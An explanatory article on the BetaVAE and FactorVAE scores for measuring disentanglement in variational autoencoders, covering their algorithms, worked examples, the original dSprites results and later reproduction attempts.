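# The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores for measuring disentanglement in variational autoencoders

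## What does it mean for a VAE's code to be disentangled?

The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores measure disentanglement, the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps different properties of an image in different parts of its internal code. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) introduced the BetaVAE score in *β-VAE*. Kim and Mnih (2018) found weaknesses in it and proposed the FactorVAE score in *Disentangling by Factorising*. To compute either score, an evaluator holds one known property fixed across a set of images and checks whether that property can be identified from the images' codes.

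Both papers study variational autoencoders (VAEs), neural networks that compress each image into a short list of numbers. Each paper also introduced a new way to train a VAE, β-VAE in the first and FactorVAE in the second. The scores share their names with these training methods, but either score works on any model that turns images into codes.

### Encoder, decoder and training objective

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the VAE as a model of how data arise. The model draws a code z from a fixed distribution called the prior, then draws an image x from p(x|z), a distribution that a neural network called the decoder computes from z. The code consists of D numbers, z_1 to z_D, called latent dimensions. The usual prior is N(0, I), under which the latent dimensions are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

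Computing which codes could have produced an image is intractable, so a second network, the encoder, approximates the answer. For each image, it outputs a mean μ_j(x) and a standard deviation σ_j(x) for every latent dimension, which together define a Gaussian distribution q(z|x) over codes. During training, the decoder receives a random draw from this distribution. Both scores use only its mean, the vector μ(x), known as the mean representation.

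Training adjusts the two networks together to maximise the following quantity, averaged over all images:

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)), with z drawn from q(z|x)

The left-hand term measures reconstruction and is high when the decoder, given a code sampled from the encoder's distribution for x, assigns a high probability to x. The other term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. For Gaussians, it equals the sum over dimensions of ½(μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − log σ_j²). A dimension with μ_j = 0 and σ_j = 1 for every image adds nothing to this sum, but it also carries no information about the image and is said to have collapsed to the prior. In a β-VAE that Higgins and colleagues examined, the informative dimensions had the largest KL values and the unused ones had values close to zero.

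β-VAE training multiplies the KL term by a weight β > 1. Higgins and colleagues hypothesised that a model with little capacity to spare, under pressure to match a prior with independent dimensions, would find it most efficient to encode independent properties separately. Their experiments supported this, at a price. Higher β often gave blurrier reconstructions, and the code could lose properties that alter only a few pixels.

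Kim and Mnih traced this price to the KL term itself. Let q(z) be the distribution of codes pooled over the whole dataset. Averaged over images, the KL term then splits in two:

average KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

Here I(x; z) is the mutual information between image and code, which reconstruction depends on. Raising β increases the penalty on both parts. FactorVAE instead keeps the weight of the KL term at 1 and subtracts a separate penalty, γ · KL(q(z) ‖ q(z_1)q(z_2)…q(z_D)). This divergence is the total correlation of the code, which is zero exactly when the latent dimensions are statistically independent. Because calculating it directly is impractical, Kim and Mnih trained a third network to distinguish real codes from codes whose dimensions they had shuffled between images, and estimated the total correlation from its outputs.

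### Datasets with known factors

Neither training method uses labels, but computing the scores requires labeled images, generated from known properties called the generative factors v_1 to v_K. Many papers use the same two synthetic datasets.

*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) contains 737,280 small black-and-white images of a single flat shape, one for each combination of 3 shapes (square, ellipse, heart), 6 scales, 40 orientations, 32 x-positions and 32 y-positions. Its documentation lists colour as a sixth factor, but the colour is always white, so a code has no colour variation to capture. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018), also called Shapes3D, contains 480,000 colour images of an object in a simple three-dimensional scene. Its six factors are floor colour, wall colour and object colour (10 values each), scale (8), shape (4) and orientation (15).

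Both datasets contain every combination of factor values exactly once, so the factors are independent. For example, knowing that a sprite is a heart doesn't help predict its size or position. Factors are rarely independent in photographs.

### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

Both papers credit their definition of disentanglement to the 2013 journal version of *Representation Learning*, a review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent. Higgins and colleagues define a disentangled representation as one where "single latent units are sensitive to changes in single generative factors" and relatively invariant to changes in the others. Bengio and colleagues describe disentangling more loosely in the review, asking for representations that separate the explanatory sources behind the data while discarding as little information as is practical. Kim and Mnih adopt the more precise definition but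 call it simplistic because it doesn't allow for factors that are correlated or arranged in a hierarchy.

Two groups independently split the idea into the same three properties. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, call them modularity, compactness and explicitness. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, call them disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, respectively. Using "disentanglement" for only one of the three properties can cause confusion, and Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) prefer "modularity" in *Measuring Disentanglement*, a review of the metrics.

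A code is modular if each latent dimension depends on at most one factor. In a table with a mark wherever a dimension responds to a factor, no column may then hold more than one mark. The following code for dSprites fails, because z_1 changes when the sprite moves sideways and also when it grows:

| Factor | z_1 | z_2 | z_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x-position | ● | | |
| y-position | | ● | |
| scale | ● | | |

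A code is compact if each factor affects only one dimension (or, in the milder wording of Ridgeway and Mozer, one or a few). Compactness concerns the rows. The code above is compact, since every row has a single mark. The next one is modular but not compact, because x-position occupies two dimensions:

| Factor | z_1 | z_2 | z_3 | z_4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x-position | ● | ● | | |
| y-position | | | ● | |
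| scale | | | | ● |

Explicitness is different in kind. A code is explicit if a simple predictor, typically a linear one, can recover the value of each factor. Marks are not enough to judge this, so the cells below describe what each dimension contains:

| Factor | z_1 | z_2 | z_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x-position | distance from the centre | | |
| y-position | | the 32 positions in scrambled order | |
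| scale | | | rises steadily with scale |

This code is perfectly modular and compact, but only scale is explicit. No predictor can tell left from right using z_1, because z_1 has lost that information. z_2 keeps all the information, but in a form that a lookup table could use and a linear predictor cannot. As Ridgeway and Mozer point out, explicitness therefore depends on the tools available to whoever reads the code.

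Eastwood and Williams computed scores from such tables. They trained a predictor for each factor and recorded how important each latent dimension was to it. They then rescaled the importances for each dimension i to sum to one, giving shares P_i1 to P_iK, and computed 1 − H(P_i), where H is the entropy with logarithms to base K. The result is 1 if the dimension matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all K. The same calculation for each factor, across dimensions, gives completeness, and the prediction error measures informativeness.

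Of these three properties, the definition in the two VAE papers essentially requires only modularity. It allows one factor to be spread over several dimensions, and it allows a dimension to be sensitive to a factor without making the factor's value easy to read.

Researchers disagree about whether disentanglement should require compactness, and the standard example is an angle. Suppose one dimension stores an object's orientation in degrees. Orientations of 1° and 359° look almost identical, but their codes are 358 units apart. If two dimensions store sin θ and cos θ instead, these codes are about 0.035 apart, while those of opposite orientations are 2 apart. The two-number code keeps similar images close together and is fully modular, but it fails the strict test of compactness. Ridgeway and Mozer conclude that modularity and explicitness, but not compactness, should define disentanglement.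 They add that forcing a network towards a minimal code may trap training in poor solutions, but accept that compact codes are easier to interpret.

Trained models show the same pattern as the example. In the β-VAE with β = 4 that Higgins and colleagues trained on dSprites, x-position, y-position and scale each took up one dimension, while rotation took up two, which resembled a cosine and a sine. Eastwood and Williams, who do keep completeness as a criterion, saw similar behaviour and attributed it to the prior, because a bell curve on a line is a poor fit for a factor whose values form a circle.

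Papers still disagree about compactness. *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) reports that disentangled representations are commonly agreed to need all three properties, whereas *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) measures all three but treats compactness as less important. The case against strictly requiring compactness seems strong for circular factors but weaker for a factor such as scale, where a second dimension is mostly redundant.

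### Why independent dimensions are not enough

Both training methods encourage statistical independence between latent dimensions, so it is tempting to measure disentanglement by measuring independence. This does not work. Take two independent factors v_1 and v_2, each following the standard bell curve, and consider the code

z_1 = (v_1 + v_2)/√2, z_2 = (v_1 − v_2)/√2

These two numbers are also independent, and each also follows the standard bell curve. The code matches the prior exactly and its total correlation is zero. Yet both dimensions respond equally to both factors, so the code is as far from modular as it could be. Eastwood and Williams note that this is an old problem in statistics, where factors with a spherically symmetric distribution are recoverable only up to a rotation. (Researchers later proved a much more general result, that unsupervised training cannot find the factors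 without built-in assumptions.)

Higgins and colleagues point out that the components from principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA) do not usually line up with the generative factors, so they reject a simple correlation check between latent dimensions. PCA projects the data onto the orthogonal directions in which they vary most, which makes the features uncorrelated. ICA aims for full independence, usually through a linear transformation, and avoids the rotation problem by assuming that at most one source is Gaussian. But Bengio and colleagues doubt that a linear transformation can adequately relate real underlying factors to complex data such as images.

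Eastwood and Williams observed the misalignment directly. They rendered 200,000 images of a teapot, varying five factors: two viewing angles and the amounts of red, green and blue. The first PCA dimension carried information about almost all of the five factors, while the first dimension of a β-VAE captured almost only the horizontal viewing angle. With random forests as predictors, average disentanglement on their measure was 0.50 for PCA and 0.90 for the β-VAE.

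The PCA code is still informative. A code can represent a factor quite explicitly while mixing it with others. When Higgins and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict factor values from codes for dSprites, PCA reached 60.7% accuracy on x-position and their β-VAE only 52.3%.

A code's dimensions can also be independent when the code contains no information about the input. As Kim and Mnih observe, this happens when every dimension collapses to the prior, which makes the total correlation zero. A measure of disentanglement therefore has to compare the code with the factors themselves.

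### Latent traversals

Before such measures existed, researchers mostly judged disentanglement by eye. The usual tool is the latent traversal, in which one encodes an image, changes a single latent dimension in small steps while keeping the others fixed, and decodes each modified code to produce a row of images. If only the size of the object changes along the row, the dimension seems to control size. Higgins and colleagues produced such rows for photographs of celebrities by moving each dimension from −3 to 3. One dimension of their β-VAE turned the head, while the corresponding dimension of an ordinary VAE also changed the person's expression, gender and glasses.

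Kim and Mnih accept that traversals help to show when a model has failed, but consider them unsuitable for comparing training methods. A fair comparison would require someone to inspect traversals for many starting images, random seeds and stages of training, which they judged too slow and too subjective. Their own results on Shapes3D show how a small sample can mislead. Traversals from the best β-VAE and the best FactorVAE model captured the factors, but across many random seeds both methods struggled to separate shape from scale. They concede that traversals were the only option for datasets without known factors.

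Traversals also test a different half of the model. The encoder supplies the starting code, and the decoder produces everything that changes along the row. The two scores use only the encoder's mean representations of images, so replacing a trained decoder with a random network would leave both scores unchanged but turn every traversal into noise. Higgins and colleagues could even score raw pixels, which have no decoder.

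The two papers' wordings of the definition reflect the same distinction. Higgins and colleagues describe how latent dimensions respond when a factor changes, which concerns the encoder. Kim and Mnih say that a change in one dimension corresponds to a change in one factor, which is closer to what a traversal shows. Because the encoder and decoder are trained together, a good encoder often comes with a well-behaved decoder, but neither score checks whether the decoder is well-behaved.

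## How is the BetaVAE score computed?

The BetaVAE score, which some papers call Z-diff, is the accuracy of a linear classifier that identifies which factor paired images share, using the differences between their codes. For example, suppose a code stores an object's size only in z_3, and many pairs of images show objects that have the same size but differ in every other respect. Within each pair, z_3 will hardly differ, while the dimensions that store position or colour usually will. The classifier can therefore use these differences to identify size as the shared factor.

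### The algorithm

Higgins and colleagues produce each data point for the classifier in five steps:

1. Choose one of the K factors at random and call its index y.
2. Draw L pairs of images. The two images in a pair share the value of v_y, and every other factor takes an independent random value in each image.
3. Encode both images in each pair l, which gives two mean representations, μ(x_l) and μ(x′_l).
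4. Subtract one from the other and take the absolute value in each dimension, |μ(x_l) − μ(x′_l)|.
5. Average over the L pairs:

d = (1/L) Σ_l |μ(x_l) − μ(x′_l)|

The result is a vector d of D non-negative numbers, d_1 to d_D, with the label y. Repeating the five steps, with a new random factor each time, gives a labelled dataset. From each vector, a linear classifier with a softmax output computes a probability for every factor k:

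p(k | d) = exp(w_k · d + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j · d + b_j)

Training adjusts the weights w_k and biases b_k. The classifier predicts the factor with the highest probability, and the score is the share of correct predictions on new data points. A code that contains no information about the factors scores 1/K on average.

The label records which factor the two images in each pair share, not the value of that factor. If the factor is scale, one pair might show two small shapes and the next pair two large ones. Other factors can also match by chance. When scale is not the shared factor, for example, two dSprites images still have the same scale one time in six.

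### Reasons for the design

Higgins and colleagues explain that the classifier's inputs are differences between codes because these vary less than raw codes and depend less on the particular images. For example, small and large shapes have very different codes, but if the two images in a pair have the same scale, the difference in the scale dimension is close to zero whether the shapes are small or large.

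The absolute value is necessary because either image of a pair is equally likely to come first, so the average of the signed differences would approach zero in every dimension, whichever factor the pairs share. Averaging over L pairs reduces the effect of coincidences, such as a pair whose x-positions happen to be almost the same.

Higgins and colleagues chose a linear classifier so that it could not do the disentangling itself. A more flexible classifier might reach high accuracy even with a badly entangled code, so its accuracy would be weak evidence about the code. They also argue that success with such a simple classifier is a sign of interpretability, so they describe the score as measuring both independence and interpretability.

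An earlier version of the test, described by Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016) in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, used pairs of images that differed in only one factor and trained the classifier to identify that factor. It did not average over pairs, and it divided each difference vector by its largest entry. With a perfect code, exactly one dimension changes between the two images, rather than exactly one staying the same as in the 2017 test. Later work adopted the 2017 version.

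### A worked example

Let three independent factors each follow the standard normal distribution, and let the code be perfect, with z_1 = v_1, z_2 = v_2 and z_3 = v_3. When the pairs share v_1, the difference in z_1 is always 0. In each of the other two dimensions, the difference is between two independent standard normal values, so it is itself normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Its absolute value averages

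√2 · √(2/π) = 2/√π ≈ 1.13

For large L, the data points therefore lie close to three locations:

| Shared factor | d_1 | d_2 | d_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_1 | 0 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| v_2 | 1.13 | 0 | 1.13 |
| v_3 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0 |

Choosing the factor whose dimension has the smallest average difference separates them. A linear classifier can apply this rule if all its biases are zero and w_k is −10 in dimension k and 0 elsewhere. At the location in the top row, the exponents are 0 for v_1 and −11.3 for each of the others, so the classifier assigns v_1 a probability above 0.9999. Because the classifier identifies every factor correctly, the score is 100%.

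Individual points scatter around these locations. For a single pair, a difference with mean 1.13 has a standard deviation of about 0.85 and falls below 0.1 about 6% of the time. Averaging over L pairs divides the standard deviation by √L, so it is 0.11 for L = 64. With a perfect code, the scatter would not matter, because the difference in the shared factor's dimension is exactly 0. In a trained encoder, that dimension still varies a little with the other factors, and averaging helps distinguish it from the rest.

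The previous section described a code that passes every test of independence but mixes two factors completely. Adding a third, clean dimension to it gives

z_1 = (v_1 + v_2)/√2, z_2 = (v_1 − v_2)/√2, z_3 = v_3

If the pairs share v_1, only v_2 can change z_1 and z_2, and it changes both by the same amount. If they share v_2, then v_1 does exactly the same. The locations are now:

| Shared factor | d_1 | d_2 | d_3 |
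|---|---|---|---|
| v_1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| v_2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| v_3 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0 |

No classifier can separate v_1 from v_2, because their data points have identical distributions. A classifier can always recognise v_3 but must guess between v_1 and v_2, so the score is 1/3 + (2/3)(1/2) = 67%. The BetaVAE score thus detects a fault that total correlation misses, but only because the code here mixes v_1 and v_2 in equal parts. With unequal parts, the top two rows would differ, and a linear classifier could use the difference to tell v_1 from v_2.

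### The original experiment

Higgins and colleagues applied the score to dSprites. They trained the classifier until convergence at a learning rate of 0.01, using Adagrad, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. They tested it on 5,000 data points.

The classifier's four classes were x-position, y-position, scale and orientation, so the chance level is 25%. Shape was not included, so a code could score 100% without representing it. Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues (2021), in *β-VAE Reproducibility*, presume that shape was left out because β-VAE had difficulty separating it from the other factors.

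Higgins and colleagues trained ten copies of each model from different random seeds and evaluated each copy three times, starting the classifier from different random weights each time. They discarded the lower half of each model's thirty scores and reported the rest, to exclude outliers from a few runs that had diverged during training.

This rule removes far more than a few outliers. If six of the ten models score 99% and the other four score 70%, the average is 87.4%, but all fifteen remaining scores are 99%, so the published result would be 99% with almost no spread. Even without any failed runs, keeping the upper half of scores that follow a bell curve raises the mean by about 0.8 standard deviations and shrinks the spread by about 40%. The published numbers therefore reflect a method's better runs. The rule raises the scores of unstable methods most. PCA gives the same components every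 time, so its published score is probably close to its true average.

Later evidence suggests that the low scores were informative. In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) note that scores can vary a lot between models with identical settings and training data. They attribute much of this to real differences in quality between the codes, and some of it to the metrics. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) trained six kinds of VAE on dSprites, with six regularisation strengths each and 50 random seeds per setting. The training method and regularisation strength together explained 64% of the variance in the BetaVAE score, leaving about a third to the random seed and noise in the score itself.

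### The published results

These are the scores that Higgins and colleagues reported:

| Code | BetaVAE score (%) |
|---|---|
| True factor values | 100 |
| DC-IGN | 99.3 ± 0.1 |
| β-VAE (β = 4) | 99.23 ± 0.1 |
| PCA | 84.9 ± 0.4 |
| InfoGAN | 73.5 ± 0.9 |
| VAE | 61.58 ± 0.5 |
| Raw pixels | 45.75 ± 0.8 |
| Untrained VAE | 44.14 ± 2.5 |
| ICA | 42.03 ± 10.6 |

DC-IGN is semi-supervised, meaning it receives some information about the factors during training. InfoGAN trains an image generator against a second network that separates real images from generated ones. The VAEs had ten latent dimensions, and PCA and ICA kept ten components.

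β-VAE matched DC-IGN without any supervision and came within a point of the true factor values. Higgins and colleagues took this as a sign of a very good disentangled representation, though they called the same model "good (while not perfect)" after examining its latent dimensions. They also found that the best values of β according to the score closely matched those they would have chosen by looking at latent traversals. This supports the score, although the same team made both judgements, on one simple dataset.

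At the bottom of the table, an untrained network scored 44% and raw pixels 46%, so 25% is too low to be a realistic floor, since neither code would be considered disentangled. This is probably because fixing a factor affects almost any function of the image. For instance, two sprites with the same x-position overlap more often than two random sprites, so fewer pixels differ between their images. The plain VAE scored 61.58%, which is 37 points above chance but only 17 points above the same network before training.

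### What does PCA's high score imply?

PCA beat the plain VAE by 23 points, which is the most puzzling result because PCA's components do not usually line up with the generative factors. Either the components line up with the factors of dSprites better than expected, or a code can score well without being aligned with them.

The linear classifiers that Higgins and colleagues trained to predict factor values, a test of explicitness alone, help to explain the result. Their full accuracies were as follows, in per cent; the chance levels follow from the number of values each factor has:

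| Code | Shape | Scale | Orientation | x-position | y-position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 50.1 | 43.0 | 20.4 | 52.3 | 49.5 |
| PCA | 43.4 | 36.1 | 6.0 | 60.7 | 60.2 |
| ICA | 59.6 | 34.4 | 7.6 | 26.0 | 25.1 |
| VAE | 41.6 | 24.1 | 8.0 | 16.5 | 18.7 |
| Untrained VAE | 39.4 | 25.3 | 6.1 | 16.7 | 14.4 |
| Chance level | 33.3 | 16.7 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

PCA represents position very explicitly, and position accounts for two of the four classes in the BetaVAE score. A classifier that always recognised a shared x-position or y-position, and otherwise guessed between scale and orientation, would score 75%. PCA scored 84.9%, so its code must also have helped somewhat to distinguish scale from orientation. This is plausible, as PCA predicted scale clearly better than the plain VAE did.

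A code can score high without a separate dimension for each factor, as long as each shared factor produces its own pattern of average differences across the ten dimensions, as in the example with unequal mixing. A linear classifier can usually separate four such patterns, even if none of the average differences is close to zero. PCA's lead is therefore weak evidence that its components are disentangled, and better evidence that the score partly reflects how clearly a code represents the factors that change many pixels.

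Explicitness cannot be the whole explanation, because ICA predicted factor values better than the plain VAE on average (30.5% against 21.8%) but had a much lower BetaVAE score. The ICA result is doubtful, however, because memory limits forced Higgins and colleagues to fit ICA separately to subsets of the data, each containing two of the three shapes, and to average the three scores.

The plain VAE's result also looks odd, because its average accuracy in predicting factor values was barely above the untrained network's 20.4%. Part of PCA's lead may therefore be due to an unusually weak VAE, and attempts to repeat the experiment support this explanation.

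### Later implementations

A common implementation is in disentanglement_lib, a library that Locatello and colleagues released with their study. It averages over 64 pairs per data point and replaces the Adagrad-trained classifier with scikit-learn's logistic regression at its default settings. This is the same kind of linear softmax model, but its solver needs no hand-picked learning rate. Locatello and colleagues preferred well-tested default implementations to custom ones whose settings may be hard to choose. The library trains the classifier on 10,000 data points and tests it on 5,000, so each score requires encoding 1.92 million images.

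On dSprites, disentanglement_lib includes shape as a fifth class. This lowers chance accuracy to 20% and makes the task harder for models that do not separate shape, so the library's scores are not comparable with the original ones.

Other groups made different choices:

- Kim and Mnih kept Adagrad and set L = 200. They trained the classifier for 10,000 steps with ten data points per step and tested it on 800 points. One evaluation took about 30 minutes on a GPU, so they could not afford longer training, even though more steps still raised the score.
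- Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, used a linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between classes.
- *NashAE* (2022) reports using the original four classes but a learning rate of 1.0 for most of the training, with convergence in every test. On another dataset, which had only two factors, nearly every model scored 100%, including models that had learned a single latent dimension.

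### Attempts to reproduce the results

Fil and colleagues repeated the dSprites experiment with the original network architecture and four random seeds. They wrote their own implementation of the score and obtained the same results with an existing one from Google, so a programming error in the score is unlikely to explain the differences. They kept all their runs. The table compares their scores with the original ones, in per cent:

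| Code | Original, 4 classes | Fil and colleagues, 4 classes: mean | Fil and colleagues, 4 classes: median | Fil and colleagues, 5 classes: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE (β = 4) | 99.23 | 89.09 ± 15.82 | 95.15 | 74.53 ± 15.06 |
| VAE | 61.58 | 82.39 ± 5.79 | 81.37 | 64.31 ± 6.56 |
| PCA | 84.9 | 88.95 ± 3.89 | 89.91 | 69.79 ± 4.22 |
| ICA | 42.03 | 83.94 ± 2.16 | 84.12 | 68.99 ± 1.68 |

The reporting rule could account for most of the difference in the β-VAE row. With β = 4, scores varied widely between runs, and the median was well above the mean, which suggests that a few poor runs pulled the mean down. Discarding the lower half would have removed them. Fil and colleagues also found that a convolutional encoder, which later papers generally use, often came close to 100% with four classes and reached about 90% with five. A score of 99% is therefore achievable, but it depends on the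 architecture, on leaving out shape and on how bad runs are handled.

The original VAE score is 21 points below the mean that Fil and colleagues obtained without discarding any scores. The reporting rule cannot explain this gap, because discarding low scores can only raise a result. Kumar and colleagues found a value close to Fil and colleagues' mean, 81.3%, for a plain VAE on dSprites. Their β-VAE scored 80.7% with β = 4 and reached 95.7% only with β = 60.

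The original advantage of β-VAE over the plain VAE was 38 points. With β = 4, it shrank to 7 points in the means of Fil and colleagues and 14 in their medians, and it disappeared in the results of Kumar and colleagues. Both groups still found that some value of β above 1 helped, so the direction of the original finding was reproduced on dSprites better than its size. The baselines changed even more. Fil and colleagues doubled the score of ICA, which they attribute to careful tuning, and their PCA had the same mean score as β-VAE.

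A high β did not help on every dataset. Fil and colleagues also tested MPI3D-toy, a set of simulated images of a robot arm that vary in seven factors, where β = 0.1 gave the best scores, followed by β = 1. They suggest that the reconstruction term is much larger relative to the KL term on such complex images, so the same β has a different effect.

They also examined the score's own settings, starting with L, for which the original paper gives no guidance. Raising L from 16 to 256 increased the average scores, especially for PCA and ICA, and made β-VAEs with different values of β harder to tell apart. The worked example shows why this can happen. The same increase in L cuts the scatter of each average difference in that example from 0.21 to 0.05, so even slight differences between the patterns for two factors become easy to detect. A large L makes the score more stable, but it also helps poorly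 disentangled codes score well.

The choice of classifier mattered less. Averaged over values of β on dSprites, the score was 77.6% with a linear classifier trained by gradient descent, 80.7% with scikit-learn's linear classifier, 78.8% with a small neural network and 80.2% with a random forest. These differences are small compared with the spread of 12 to 13 points between runs. Fil and colleagues conclude that the original concern about nonlinear classifiers was unfounded. The results could also mean that restricting the score to linear classifiers does little to stop entangled codes from scoring well. After averaging, the data points for each factor cluster around one location, so a linear classifier can already separate most of what a nonlinear one could.

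## How is the FactorVAE score computed, and what did it change?

The FactorVAE score, which some papers call Z-min variance, is the accuracy of a classifier that identifies the fixed factor from a single index: that of the latent dimension that varies least across a batch of images sharing the factor's value. Kim and Mnih designed it in response to three complaints about the BetaVAE score:

- The BetaVAE score may depend on how the evaluator trains the linear classifier, including the optimiser, the initial weights and the number of training steps.
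- A linear classifier can succeed when each factor corresponds to a combination of several dimensions, although their definition of disentanglement calls for a single one.
- A code that has separated only K − 1 of the K factors can still score 100%, which they considered the most important fault.

### The algorithm

The evaluator first removes every collapsed dimension from the code, because random fluctuations could otherwise cause such a dimension to be selected in a vote. The evaluator then encodes the full dataset, or a large random sample of it, and records the standard deviation s_j of the mean representation in each remaining dimension j.

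Each data point, called a vote, takes five steps:

1. Choose one of the K factors at random, call its index k, and choose a value for it.
2. Draw a batch of L images that all have this value of v_k, while every other factor takes an independent random value in each image.
3. Encode the images, which gives L mean representations, μ(x_1) to μ(x_L).
4. Divide each dimension by its standard deviation s_j and compute its variance across the batch.
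5. Record the index of the dimension with the smallest variance, together with k.

In symbols, the normalised variance of dimension j and the recorded index a are

u_j = Var_l(μ_j(x_l) / s_j) = Var_l(μ_j(x_l)) / s_j², a = argmin_j u_j

In a perfectly disentangled code, fixing the x-position reduces the variance of the dimension that stores it to 0. The other dimensions keep a variance of about 1, so every vote for x-position records the same index.

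After M votes, the evaluator builds a table in which V_jk is the number of votes that combine dimension j with factor k. The classifier predicts the factor that occurs most often with the recorded dimension:

C(j) = argmax_k V_jk

The score is the classifier's accuracy, meaning the share of votes for which C(a) equals k. Kim and Mnih mistakenly call both this score and the BetaVAE score the classifier's "error rate", but they treat high values as good and give 1/K as the accuracy of random guessing in their appendix.

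The classifier can be built by counting because its only input is the index of one dimension, so any deterministic classifier is a list that assigns one factor to each dimension. Choosing the most common factor for each dimension gives the fewest errors on the votes in the table. There are no weights to train, and the same votes always give the same classifier unless factors tie.

The law of total variance shows what a vote measures. Averaged over the values of v_k, and for large batches, the normalised variance is

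u_j = 1 − Var(E[μ_j | v_k]) / Var(μ_j)

The fraction on the right is the share of dimension j's variance that factor k explains, so a vote for factor k tends to go to the dimension where this share is largest. Even the largest share can be small, because the classifier receives only the dimension's index, not the size of the variance.

### From votes to a score

Suppose a β-VAE trained on dSprites has five surviving dimensions, two of which encode orientation. The evaluator leaves out shape and collects 200 votes for each of the other four factors. The table might look like this, with the largest count for each dimension in bold:

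| Fixed factor | z_1 | z_2 | z_3 | z_4 | z_5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x-position | **190** | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| y-position | 6 | **188** | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| scale | 2 | 3 | **180** | 8 | 7 |
| orientation | 5 | 7 | 48 | **80** | **60** |

The classifier assigns z_1 to x-position, z_2 to y-position, z_3 to scale, and both z_4 and z_5 to orientation. It is right for 190 + 188 + 180 + 80 + 60 = 698 of the 800 votes, so the score is 87.25%.

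Encoding orientation in two dimensions does not lower the FactorVAE score, because the classifier can assign both dimensions to orientation. Like the BetaVAE score, the FactorVAE score therefore does not require compactness. The 48 orientation votes in the z_3 column do lower the score. They would arise if z_3 responded to orientation as well as to scale, which is a failure of modularity.

However, the classifier can match each dimension to only one factor. With three surviving dimensions and four equally frequent factors, it could identify at most three factors and score at most 75%. This limit prevents a code that has left out one factor from reaching 100%, provided the evaluator has removed the collapsed dimensions.

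### Testing on the same votes

The example uses the same 800 votes to build the classifier and to test it. This biases the score upwards, because the most common factor's lead in a column is partly due to chance.

The bias is clearest for a code that contains no information about the factors. Suppose there are five factors and ten surviving dimensions, and each vote is equally likely to land in any cell of the table. Any classifier would be right 20% of the time on new votes. With 800 votes, each column receives about 80, or 16 per factor on average, but the largest of the five counts averages about 20.6. The classifier would therefore appear to be right 26% of the time if tested on the votes used to build it. The same calculation gives about 38% for 100 votes and 22% for 10,000.

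The bias also grows with the number of dimensions, because each column then receives fewer votes. With 50 dimensions and 800 votes, a code with no information would score about a third. Kim and Mnih note that random guessing gives an accuracy of 1/K for any number of latent dimensions, but for a majority-vote classifier this is true only on votes that were not used to build it.

The bias is almost zero for a good code, because every winner in the table above leads by more than 50 votes and another sample would almost certainly produce the same classifier. Reusing votes therefore mainly raises the scores of poor codes, which narrows the gap between them and good ones. Kim and Mnih describe a single set of votes and do not mention a separate test set, while later implementations use new votes for testing.

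### Rescaling, reordering and discrete codes

Multiplying a dimension by a constant c multiplies both its variance within the batch and its variance over the full dataset by c², so the ratio u_j and the vote stay the same. Adding a constant to a dimension or reversing its sign has no effect either.

Without the division by s_j, differences in scale could affect which dimension gets the vote. Suppose z_1 encodes x-position and has a standard deviation of 10, while every other dimension has a standard deviation of 1. If fixing the x-position removes 98% of the variance of z_1, the remaining variance is 0.02 × 100 = 2. The dimensions unrelated to x-position have a variance of only 1, so one of them would get the vote instead of z_1. Such differences in scale are typical of PCA, whose components come in order of decreasing variance.

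Reordering the dimensions only reorders the columns of the vote table, so the largest count in each column and the sum of these counts stay the same. Rotating the code mixes its dimensions and can change the score, as it should in a test of whether individual dimensions line up with factors.

The BetaVAE score has no normalisation step. In principle, its linear classifier can compensate for a rescaled dimension by changing the corresponding weight. It may compensate only partly if it is trained for a limited number of gradient steps or with scikit-learn's default penalty on large weights.

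Some models have discrete dimensions, whose values are categories rather than quantities. Ordinary variance makes little sense for them, because it depends on how one happens to number the categories. For such dimensions, Kim and Mnih use a definition of variance due to the statistician Corrado Gini, which compares all pairs of values in the batch:

Var(x) = 1/(2L(L − 1)) · Σ_i Σ_j d(x_i, x_j)

Here d is 0 if the two values are the same and 1 if they differ. Replacing d with the squared difference (x_i − x_j)² gives the usual sample variance, so the formula extends ordinary variance to categories. For example, if four images have the values A, A, B and C, 10 of the 12 ordered pairs of different images have different values, so the variance is 10/(2 × 4 × 3) ≈ 0.42. If all four images had the value A, the variance would be 0.

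### Comparison with the BetaVAE score

The two scores share a basic plan but differ in almost every detail:

| Step | BetaVAE score | FactorVAE score |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed dimensions | Kept | Removed |
| Images behind one data point | L pairs; the shared value can change from pair to pair | L images, all with the same value |
| Scaling | None | Division by the standard deviation over the full data |
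| Summary of each dimension | Average absolute difference | Normalised variance |
| Input to the classifier | All D averages | Index of the smallest variance |
| Classifier | Linear, with trained weights | Majority vote, from counts |
| Choices left to the evaluator | L, number of data points, optimiser, learning rate, training steps | L, number of votes, rule for collapsed dimensions |

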